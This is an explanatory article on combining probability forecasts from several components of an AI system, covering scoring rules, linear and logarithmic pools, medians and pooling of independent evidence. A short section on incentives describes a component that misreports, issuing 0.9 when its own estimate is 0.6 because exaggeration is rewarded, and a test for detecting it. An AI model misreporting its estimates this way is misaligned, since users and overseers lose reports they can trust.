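# Combining the forecasts of several components inside one AI system

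## What is being combined and how a forecast is judged

Forecast combination turns several probabilities for one event into a single probability. Weather services and economists used it long before language models existed. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of public events, routinely combines their estimates into a "community prediction". On a yes/no question, this is the median of the participants' estimates, with more weight on recent ones.

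Forecasts can also be combined inside one AI system. Its builder may put one question to a language model twenty times, to four different models, or to several agents that each search the news, and must then decide which single number the system returns. A component is any part of the system that issues its own forecast. The aggregator is the rule or model that turns the components' forecasts into a single pooled forecast.

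### Four kinds of component

The easiest components to obtain are repeated samples from one model. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt leads to a different chain of reasoning on each run and often to a different forecast. The samples share the same training and usually the same retrieved news, so they also share many of their mistakes. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament in a field of 173 bots, runs several research processes in parallel and then aggregates over multiple runs, according to its developer. Metaculus does not attribute the win to any part of this design.

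A builder can also ask several different models. Nostreambot, which came 11th in the same tournament and was the best open-source entry, puts each question to a group of leading models and by default takes the median of their forecasts. Its developer includes xAI's Grok because its forecasts correlate only weakly with those of the other models.

A third kind of component is the agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as web search. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of FutureSearch's agent product, which was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had sent out three research agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. An agent that only fetches documents is not a component in the sense used here, because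 it gives no forecast, but many systems also have each agent give a probability. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents search news sources, a supervisor agent reconciles differing forecasts of the same event, and a statistical correction then adjusts for the biases of language models.

The last kind is found inside a single network. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum. The final step converts that sum into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. One part of the network may raise the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by two units while another lowers it by one. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the net lead of one unit gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73. Neither part outputs its own forecast, so an analyst who wants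 one has to work out what the network would have returned from that part alone, and the answer depends on what the analyst substitutes for the rest.

### Three ways to obtain a probability

The most direct way is to read the token probabilities. The builder words the question so that the next token should be "Yes" or "No", then looks up the probability the network assigns to each. If "Yes" gets 0.63, "No" gets 0.27 and other tokens get the rest, rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.7 for "Yes".

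A second way is to ask the model to write a percentage in its answer, as Metaculus does in the prompt for its own bots. The prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview and supplies the question, its exact criteria and a summary of the news. The model must then write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer. Its last line must be a probability between 0 and 100%.

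The third way is to ask for a plain yes or no many times and count. Fourteen yeses in twenty samples give 0.7.

These methods can disagree even when the model and the evidence stay the same. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance of an event on every run, and answers a yes/no question with the likelier outcome. It will answer "Yes" in all twenty of twenty runs, so the count will give 1.0 where the stated percentage gives 0.7. The count measures how often the model gives a particular answer, which is different from the chance of the event.

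The frequency of "Yes" in direct answers also depends on temperature, a setting builders can use to sharpen or flatten a model's random draws. At a temperature of 1, the frequency approaches the token probability, say 0.7. At 0.5, the same network answers "Yes" about 84% of the time, and at zero it always does. Small samples also add noise. With ten draws and a true rate of 0.7, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.14.

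Token probabilities have a different weakness. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the reasoning ends with "so this will probably happen", the token "Yes" may get a probability near 1 because it is the natural continuation of that text. The probability then reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning rather than how likely the event is. A stated percentage avoids this problem, but the model learned from human writing, in which 70% is more common than 73%, so it may favor round numbers. Nothing in the network forces the stated percentage to match the token probability.

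None of the three has a special claim to be the model's real belief. A builder can choose among them only by testing which one best predicts outcomes. Builders should also be wary of combining one component's token probability with another's stated percentage, since the two may differ for reasons unrelated to the event. Many systems avoid this by sampling stated percentages several times and pooling those.

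### Scores

Three components might give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 that a company will file for a stock-market listing before a certain date. Once the date has passed, each forecast can be scored in two standard ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

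| Forecast | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, event does not happen | Log score, event happens | Log score, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |

If the event happens, the boldest component looks best, and if it does not, the boldest looks worst. This might seem to reward a gamble. It does not, and the reason is the property that makes both scores useful. Suppose that a component believes the chance is 0.6 and considers reporting some other number r. By its own lights it faces a 0.6 chance of the penalty (1 − r)² and a 0.4 chance of the penalty r², so its expected Brier score is

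0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.6)².

The second term is zero when r is 0.6 and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the lowest expected score, 0.24. The expected score is 0.25 for a report of 0.7, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.40 for 1. For any belief p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which does not depend on the report, plus the squared difference between the report and the belief.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but many natural-looking scores are not. One example is the distance between forecast and outcome, which differs from the Brier score only in not being squared. Under this rule, a component that believes an event has probability 0.6 and reports r expects a penalty of 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r, or 0.6 −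 0.2r, which falls as r rises. Its expected penalty is 0.48 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.40 if it reports complete certainty.

The Brier and log scores diverge for forecasts near 0 or 1. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a forecast of 0.999 gets 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The log scores for the same forecasts are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of exactly 1 gets minus infinity. A builder who uses the log score has to keep the components' forecasts away from 0 and 1, because one confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts.

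A component is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events to which it assigns 0.7 happen. Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts rather than of a single forecast, and it is only part of what makes a forecaster good. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A component that assigns 0.6 to every question is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another component assigns 0.9 to 60 of the questions, of which 54 turn out "yes", and 0.15 to the other 40, of which 6 do. It is also calibrated, but it separates likely events from unlikely ones, and its Brier score is 0.105.

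All of these measures need a lot of data. Suppose the right probability in the running example is 0.7, and the same situation recurs on many independent questions. The component that forecasts 0.7 will have a better Brier score than the one that forecasts 0.6, but only by an average of 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.09. It takes about 340 questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. If an aggregator ranks components after thirty questions, the ranking will mostly reflect luck unless the components differ by far more than this.

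### What an incentive is for software

A component has an incentive when some process favours one kind of output over another, whether or not the component wants anything. Three such processes are common in AI systems. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely. In selection, a developer tries many prompts or models and keeps those with the best results. In weighting, an aggregator gives more influence to components that scored well before. If any of these processes uses the unsquared penalty described above, exaggerated forecasts will become more common or get more weight.

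The Metaculus tournament's ranking rule shows how such a process works on a whole population of bots. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores over all questions, because an average would let a bot reach the top through luck on a handful of them. In spring 2026, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. The rule rewards answering more questions, as Metaculus intends, and developers who want the prize money will build bots that do so, even if the bots themselves have no preference about it.

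This way of speaking lets us distinguish two faults that look alike from outside. A component errs when its own estimate is off, for example because it relied on a stale article and arrived at 0.9 when better evidence supported 0.6. A component misreports when its estimate is 0.6 but it issues 0.9 because 0.9 is rewarded more. The aggregator receives 0.9 either way. Even a long record doesn't show which fault occurred, because overconfidence and exaggeration both produce 0.9 forecasts that come true only 60% of the time.

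Better evidence or a statistical correction helps a component that errs, but a component that misreports needs a different reward. An auditor can look for misreporting by holding the evidence fixed and changing what the component stands to gain. If an agent that knows how its answers will count changes its forecast from 0.9 to 0.6 when only accuracy is at stake, the first figure was a misreport. This test may not work on a network that has trained for long enough on a bad reward, because the network may no longer contain an estimate of 0.6. In that case, its report of 0.9 matches its own estimate and is an error rather than a misreport.

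### Where combined AI forecasters stand

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting public events. The top system, from Cassi AI, is a combined forecaster in which a group of models makes forecasts and another language model analyses their reasoning and issues the final forecast. The institute could not distinguish Cassi's accuracy from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), but this does not show that they are equal. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison also relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

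On September 5th an AI became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in under 150 hours. The article does not describe the bot's design, so the win is not evidence for combining forecasts. The Cup's horizon is also only four months, and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that enters such contests, likens Cup results to exhibition matches.

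Metaculus's separate comparison of bots with its Pro forecasters bears more directly on combination because both sides are pools. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. The bot team's average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which on yes/no questions would mean giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for that summer, a gap far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots mattered much more than that gap. The −0.26 is for a pool of the ten best bots, and a pool of all 274 scored −12.08.

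## Averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds or taking the median

In the example of the company that may file for a stock-market listing, the three components forecast 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If the builder has no reason to trust one more than another, the obvious way to combine them is the plain average, 0.733. This is a linear pool with equal weights. A linear pool multiplies each component's probability by a weight and adds the results, using weights that are never negative and sum to 1.

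A logarithmic pool uses a geometric average instead. With equal weights, it multiplies the three probabilities of "yes" and takes the cube root, which gives 0.723. The same calculation for "no" gives 0.229. These sum to 0.952, so the pool divides both by 0.952, which gives 0.760 for "yes". On a yes/no question, it is quicker to average the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The three forecasts have log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20, which average 1.15, and the probability with log-odds of 1.15 is 0.760. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the two calculations always agree.

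The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, which here is 0.700. With an even number of components, it is usually the average of the middle two forecasts.

The logarithmic pool is the highest of the three because log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. Moving from 0.5 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while moving from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40, so the component at 0.9 has more influence than it does in a plain average. If all the forecasts are on the same side of 0.5, the logarithmic pool is at least as far from 0.5 as the linear pool.

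The three methods can differ enough to affect a decision. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) imagine a governor who must decide whether to evacuate Miami when three equally trusted weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hit. Averaging the probabilities gives 35%, averaging the log-odds gives 31%, and taking the median gives 25%.

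The team behind ForecastBench, the benchmark on which AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, built its own ensembles from nine forecasts per question, using three language models with three prompts each. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team compared the median, the geometric mean and the "geometric mean of log odds". The last name presumably means the geometric mean of the odds, which is the logarithmic pool, because log-odds can be negative. The plain geometric mean skips the rescaling step, so it would give 0.723 on the listing question, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" would not sum to 1.

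### What each average minimises

The linear and logarithmic pools are both best compromises between the components, but they measure disagreement in opposite directions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), which is the expected log score that a forecaster who believes P loses by reporting Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) ln[P(o)/Q(o)], summed over the outcomes o.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, but it depends on their order. A forecaster who believes 0.6 and reports 0.9 expects to lose 0.31 in log score by misreporting, while one who believes 0.9 and reports 0.6 expects to lose 0.23. The pooled forecast P that is closest to the components' forecasts Pᵢ, given weights wᵢ, therefore depends on the direction in which the divergence is measured. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent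 Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* that one direction leads to the linear pool and the other to the logarithmic pool.

One way is to take each component's own view as correct and ask how much it would expect to lose by reporting P. The weighted total is

Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P) = (a part that does not depend on P) − Σ [Σ wᵢPᵢ(o)] ln P(o).

The term in square brackets is the linear pool, so minimizing the total means maximizing Σ [linear pool] ln P(o). This sum is the expected log score of a forecaster who believes the linear pool and reports P. Because the log score is strictly proper, the best report is the linear pool itself.

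The other way is to take P as correct and ask how much the components' reports would lose:

Σ wᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ) = Σ P(o) ln P(o) − Σ P(o) ln Π Pᵢ(o)^wᵢ.

The product Π Pᵢ(o)^wᵢ is the weighted geometric average before rescaling. If Z is its sum over all outcomes (0.952 in the listing example) and Q is the logarithmic pool, the product equals Z times Q(o), and the whole expression becomes KL(P‖Q) − ln Z. Since Z does not depend on P, the minimum is at P = Q.

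The direction of the KL divergence matters most when probabilities are near zero. KL(Pᵢ‖P) grows without limit as P approaches zero on an outcome to which a component gives some probability, so the linear pool keeps some probability on every such outcome. KL(P‖Pᵢ) grows without limit as a component's probability for an outcome approaches zero while P still gives that outcome some probability, so the logarithmic pool lowers the outcome's probability.

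### Adding the logits of several networks

A logit is the score a network gives a possible outcome. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If network i gives outcome o the logit zᵢ(o), its probability for o is therefore proportional to exp(zᵢ(o)).

Suppose a builder averages the logits of several networks, with weights wᵢ, and applies softmax to the result. The probability of o is then proportional to

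exp(Σ wᵢzᵢ(o)) = Π [exp(zᵢ(o))]^wᵢ,

and so to Π Pᵢ(o)^wᵢ, because the total that each network divides by is the same for every outcome and cancels in the final rescaling. This is the logarithmic pool. A builder who applies softmax to each network separately and then averages the probabilities gets the linear pool.

Lee and colleagues treat any network whose logits are a sum of parts as a logarithmic pool, and their theory of sub-agents rests on this. But the weights in an average sum to 1, while a plain sum gives each part a weight of 1, so the weights of three parts sum to 3. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, call this multiplicative pooling. On the listing question, adding the log-odds instead of averaging them gives 3.45, or a probability of 0.969, which is higher than any component's forecast. Adding triples the log-odds of the logarithmic pool, and such sharpening makes sense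 only if the components have seen different evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier transformer example, in which two parts shift the score of "Yes" by +2 and −1. Alone, these shifts correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27. An equally weighted logarithmic pool of the two would give 0.62, whereas the network gives 0.73.

### Splitting and merging outcomes

Suppose the builder asks when the company will file, with three possible answers: the first half of the year, the second half, or not at all. One component gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, and another gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. Both give a 0.5 chance of no filing, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric averages, which are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.5, and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the chance of no filing to 0.625. If the builder merges the two halves of the year into a single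 answer before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives 0.5.

Logarithmic pooling shifts probability from outcomes on which the components disagree to outcomes on which they agree, because the geometric average of two unequal numbers is smaller than their ordinary average. Elkin and Pettigrew give an example in which two people agree on a 50% chance of no rain but differ over whether any rain will be heavy or light. The logarithmic pool raises the chance of no rain to about 51.5%.

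The linear pool avoids this because it is eventwise independent, meaning that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the components' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that this lets a group pool a complicated set of forecasts one event at a time, and that whoever writes the list of possible answers cannot shift the pooled probability of "snow" by adding "hail". The drawback is that when a component knows a lot about one outcome and little about another, giving it a different weight for each can produce pooled probabilities that do not sum to 1.

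Dietrich and List also doubt that the property is always desirable. They see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should ignore what each forecaster thinks about snow and wind separately.

The medians of the components' probabilities for each outcome can fail to sum to 1. If three components assign (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) to three outcomes, the median for each outcome is 0.3, so the medians sum to 0.9. A builder can rescale them to sum to 1, but the answer will still depend on how the question divides the outcomes.

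### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

When new evidence arrives, a system can update each component's forecast and then pool the updated forecasts, or it can pool the forecasts first and then update the result. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer either way, a property called external Bayesianity.

Suppose a report appears that is four times as likely if the company will not file as if it will. By Bayes' rule, the odds of filing fall to a quarter, which lowers the components' forecasts from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.27, 0.37 and 0.69. The logarithmic pool gives 0.441 whether the components revise their forecasts before pooling or the system revises the original pooled forecast of 0.760. The linear pool gives 0.444 if the components revise first, but 0.407 if the system revises the pooled forecast.

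Dietrich and List give a short proof that a logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the update comes before or after pooling. If L(o) is the likelihood of the new evidence under outcome o, updating multiplies each component's probability by L(o), apart from rescaling. The pool then contains the factor L(o) raised to the sum of the weights. Since the weights sum to 1, this factor is L(o), the same as if the update had come after pooling. If the logits of three networks are added without weighting, the weights sum to 3, so evidence that every network reads is counted three times.

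Dietrich and List argue that a rule without external Bayesianity can be manipulated, because someone who controls when information comes out can influence the pooled forecast. Elkin and Pettigrew are less sure that the property is worth having. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, then learn that she did. It seems right to now give more weight to the one who expected the win, but external Bayesianity keeps the weights fixed.

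They also cite a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa showing that updating a linear pool makes this adjustment automatically. The updated pool equals a linear pool of the revised forecasts, with each component's old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the news. In the listing example, the component at 0.6 gave the bad news the highest probability, so its effective weight rises from 0.33 to 0.41, while that of the component at 0.9 falls to 0.24. These changes in weight account for the whole difference between 0.444 and 0.407.

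### Vetoes and clipping

If one component in a logarithmic pool gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pooled probability is also zero, however many others disagree. A probability near zero has nearly the same effect. Suppose a fourth component joins the three on the listing question, and all four have equal weight.

| Fourth component's forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
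| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.65 |

The logarithmic pool is very sensitive to differences in a language model's answers that may be meaningless. A model that writes "0%" may be rounding, and a component that answers "No" ten times out of ten may still be unsure. A formatting fault can also force the pooled probability to zero if the system records an unreadable answer as zero. When Douven asked 15 models for probabilities, his software could not read Gemini Flash's first answer on 88% of the items.

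If one component reports 0 and another reports 1, the logarithmic pool is undefined, because averaging their log-odds would mean adding minus infinity to plus infinity. Formal treatments of the logarithmic pool therefore usually exclude probabilities of exactly zero.

The simplest remedy is clipping, which moves any forecast outside a chosen range to the nearest end. If the range is 0.01 to 0.99, a fourth forecast of zero becomes 0.01 and the pool returns 0.43. If the range is 0.05 to 0.95, the pool returns 0.53. The builder's choice of range can matter as much as a component's forecast, so it needs testing on past questions. Clipping also breaks external Bayesianity near the ends of the range, because a forecast at the limit cannot move past it when more evidence arrives.

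It is sometimes right for one agent's forecast to veto the others. If an agent has found an official notice that the company has been dissolved, its forecast of zero is better than any average, and the linear pool's 0.55 is badly wrong. Clipping removes such well-founded zeros as well as those caused by rounding. Lee and colleagues consider the veto an important property of the logarithmic pool, but their components are sub-agents with preferences, and the veto protects them from outcomes they detest. For components that only forecast, the veto's value depends on how often a forecast near zero reflects real knowledge.

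### Why no rule has every desirable property

By 1986 the literature on pooling was large enough that *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) sorted the proposed solutions into a taxonomy, with an annotated bibliography. Much of the theory uses the axiomatic method, in which theorists list the properties a good pooling rule should have and then work out which rules, if any, have them all.

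Aczél and Wagner proved the central theorem in 1980, and McConway in 1981. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have eventwise independence and also return the components' forecast when they all give the same one. To see why, suppose a rule uses a formula D to compute the pooled probability of any event from the components' probabilities for that event. Let x be the list of their probabilities that the company files in the first half of the year, and y the list for the second half. The pooled probability for the whole year must equal the sum of those for the two halves, so D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only formulas that satisfy this and never give a negative probability are weighted sums, and the weights must sum to 1 for the rule to return a forecast that all the components share. The theorem holds even without assuming that D is the same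 for every event.

Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian for all possible forecasts only if one component has all the weight. This completes the argument that no rule using more than one component's forecast can satisfy eventwise independence, respect for unanimity and external Bayesianity.

The conflict disappears on a single yes/no question because there are no outcomes to merge. D then requires only that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1, and they do when log-odds are averaged. The logarithmic pool therefore has all four properties as long as no component reports 0 or 1. The conflict returns when a system must answer linked questions consistently, such as whether the company will file by June and whether it will file by December.

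If every component treats two events as unrelated, the pooled forecast should arguably do so too. Suppose one component gives two unrelated events a chance of 0.2 each and another gives each 0.8. Their probabilities that both events happen are 0.04 and 0.64, so the linear pool gives 0.34. But the pool also gives each event 0.5, so the chance of both would be 0.25 if it treated them as unrelated. Dietrich and List report that logarithmic pools also fail this test for some forecasts. They do not think every such failure matters, since the components may have judged the events unrelated by accident rather than from understanding their causes. Elkin and Pettigrew take the failures more seriously, because a group that bets on the pooled probabilities may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

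Elkin and Pettigrew also describe the option of returning all the components' forecasts as a set, which satisfies every property on their list once those properties are restated for sets. But a user who needs one probability can't tell from the set {0.6, 0.7, 0.9} what probability to use, and, as they acknowledge, this approach treats an absurd forecast the same as a sensible one.

### Matching the pool to the score

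Neyman and Roughgarden take the system's scoring rule as given and ask which pooled forecast guarantees the largest improvement, whatever the outcome, over picking a component at random with probabilities equal to the weights. The answer is the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the log score.

The table shows the improvement over a randomly chosen component on the listing question. A positive number means that the pool scores better.

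| Pool | Brier, company files | Brier, it does not | Log score, company files | Log score, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (0.733) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.153 |
| Logarithmic (0.760) | 0.029 | −0.024 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Median (0.700) | −0.003 | 0.063 | −0.032 | 0.270 |

Each pool gains the same amount over a randomly chosen component under its matching score, whether or not the company files. The logarithmic pool does worse than a randomly chosen component under the Brier score if the company does not file. The median does worse than a randomly chosen component under both scores if the company files.

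For a yes/no question, the matching pool depends on how much better each forecast scores if the event happens than if it does not, which Neyman and Roughgarden call the forecast's exposure. The matching pool is the forecast whose exposure equals the weighted average of the components' exposures. With the Brier score, negated so that higher is better, the exposure of a forecast p is 2p − 1. Averaging this is the same as averaging probabilities, which gives the linear pool. With the log score, the exposure is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log-odds, and averaging log-odds gives the logarithmic pool.

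The pool's exposure equals the average exposure of the components, so the pool improves on their average score by the same amount whatever the outcome. No other forecast can guarantee a larger improvement, because it would have to score better than the pool both when the event happens and when it does not. It would then have a better expected score even for someone whose belief equals the pool, which is impossible under a strictly proper score. The method extends to other proper scores and, for most of the common ones, to questions with more than two outcomes.

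The guarantee compares the pool with a random component rather than the best one. If the company files, the component at 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01, while the linear pool has 0.071. For the Brier score, the guaranteed gain is the variance of the components' forecasts, so it is largest when they disagree most, whether or not any of them is accurate. The theorem also applies to the worst outcome, however likely each outcome is, so a logarithmic pool can still have a better average Brier score over many questions if the events it pushes towards certainty usually happen.

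### Choosing a rule

When the components nearly agree, the choice of method hardly matters. Forecasts of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 give 0.70 under all three methods. The choice matters most for rare events. If three components put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, averaging the probabilities gives 3.7%, while averaging the log-odds or taking the median gives about 1%. A user might reasonably pay for protection at 3.7% but not at 1%.

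The linear pool is the safest default for questions with several outcomes, especially if users will add the outcomes together in different ways, because its answers do not depend on how the builder divided them up. For isolated yes/no questions, the logarithmic pool has better theoretical properties, and it is the natural choice if forecasts are judged by the log score. It needs clipping and a check that extreme forecasts are intentional. If forecasts are judged by the Brier score, the linear pool has the corresponding guarantee.

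The median is useful when the components might make wild errors. If the highest forecast on the listing question changes from 0.9 to 0.999, the linear pool rises from 0.733 to 0.766 and the logarithmic pool from 0.760 to 0.938, while the median stays at 0.700. This insensitivity is a drawback when there is good reason for a near-certain forecast.

A builder with a record of resolved questions can use it to test the three rules or to fit weights. On 94 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all 15 models, Douven found that two aggregators with fitted weights had lower Brier scores than the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median.

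## Combining components that have seen different evidence

On a yes/no question, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all return a number between the lowest forecast and the highest. This is a mistake when the components hold separate evidence. Suppose three agents look into the stock-market listing, each starting from a forecast of 0.5. One finds that the company has hired an investment bank, another that it has replaced its auditor, and the third that it has added independent directors to its board. Each discovery alone justifies raising the forecast to 0.7. Anyone who knew all three facts would put the chance well above 0.7, but all three methods return 0.7.

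*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters both report 2/3 because they watched the same flip, the right pooled forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, it is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

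### Adding log-odds and removing the extra priors

Let O₀ be the prior odds, the odds on the event before any component has seen the evidence. Component i then sees evidence with likelihood ratio Lᵢ, the probability of that evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if it will not. By Bayes' rule, the component's odds become Oᵢ = O₀Lᵢ.

Now assume that the evidence is conditionally independent: for someone who already knew the outcome, one component's evidence would be no help in predicting another's. The likelihood ratios of k components then multiply, and a forecaster with all the evidence would have odds of

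O = O₀ × L₁L₂…Lₖ = O₁O₂…Oₖ / O₀^(k−1).

Taking logarithms gives the rule for the pooled forecast:

pooled log-odds = (sum of the components' log-odds) − (k − 1) × (prior log-odds).

Each component's forecast already includes the prior, so the sum of k forecasts counts it k times, and k − 1 copies must be subtracted. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) finds the same subtraction in a wide family of Bayesian models, although the scale on which the forecasts add up varies by model.

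The log-odds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 sum to 3.45, or a probability of 0.969. This is the right pooled forecast if the prior is 0.5, which has log-odds of zero. A prior of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85, and subtracting this twice raises the total to 5.14, or a probability of 0.994. The lower prior leads to a higher forecast because moving a component from 0.3 to 0.9 takes stronger evidence than moving it from 0.5 to 0.9. With a prior of 0.9, the same three forecasts give 0.28, which is lower than any of them, because the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 now reflect evidence against a listing and the forecast of 0.9 reflects no evidence either way.

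Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 30% there reflects evidence of rain, even though it is below 50%. If two components with separate evidence both report 30%, the formula gives 62%. A builder who treated 50% as the neutral starting point would get 16% from the same two reports.

### Counting the same evidence more than once

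Suppose instead that three components read the same documents and all report 0.7. The right answer is 0.7, but with a prior of 0.5 the formula gives 0.927, because it multiplies by the same likelihood ratio three times. Ten samples from one model, each reporting 0.7, would give 0.9998, so a builder could reach near-certainty on almost any question just by drawing more samples.

Many systems fall between these cases, as when every agent gets the same news summary and then runs its own searches. The formula still works if the builder asks a component for a forecast from the summary alone and uses that as the prior. If that forecast is 0.7, the listing forecasts combine to 0.853. If it is 0.8, they combine to 0.663, below the linear pool's 0.733, because two of the three agents then found evidence that lowered their estimates. Lichtendahl and colleagues call a move back towards the original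 prior "anti-extremizing" and show that shared information can justify it.

Components can also fail the independence condition even when their observations are unrelated to each other, because the observations may interact. For example, a company's hiring of a bank and its founder's wish to sell might each point to a listing, but together point to a private sale. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar construct a case in which two components learn unrelated facts. If both report 0.6 in a case of this kind, the best pooled forecast can be anything from 0.4 to 1, depending on how the facts interact.

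Evidence about a general rate also violates the condition. In one model that Lichtendahl and colleagues describe, the event is a loan default, and the components learn about the default rate from past borrowers. Suppose two components initially treat every default rate as equally likely, and each sees two borrowers default. Each should then report a 0.75 probability of default for the next loan. If they saw four different borrowers, the combined evidence supports 0.833, but adding the log-odds gives 0.9. The four cases bear on the next loan only through the default rate, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent signs about that loan. If the components have one borrower in common, the right answer is 0.8, and if they saw the same two, it is 0.75.

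### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever the forecasts differ and more than one has nonzero weight. The pool also lacks sharpness, meaning its forecasts stay too close to the event's overall frequency.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two components each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each component reports 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated. When both report 0.8, the linear pool is 0.8, but the event happens in 94% of such cases. When both report 0.2, the pool is 0.2, but the event happens in 6% of cases. When they disagree, the equally weighted pool is 0.5, which is correct.

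The general proof is short. Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), P the linear pool and D the weighted variance of the components' forecasts around P, and let E stand for an average over all questions. If a component with forecasts pᵢ is calibrated, then E[Ypᵢ] = E[pᵢ²]. Adding these up with the weights wᵢ gives

E[YP] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²] = E[P²] + E[D].

If the pool were also calibrated, E[YP] would equal E[P²], so E[D] would be zero, which is possible only if the components never disagree.

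*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the degree of underconfidence as 2E[D]. For the Brier score, this is the gap between the score implied by the pool's own probabilities and its actual score, which in the example are 0.189 and 0.131. Disagreement makes the pool more underconfident but also more accurate, as either component alone would score 0.160. The formula for independent evidence would do better still, with a score of 0.118.

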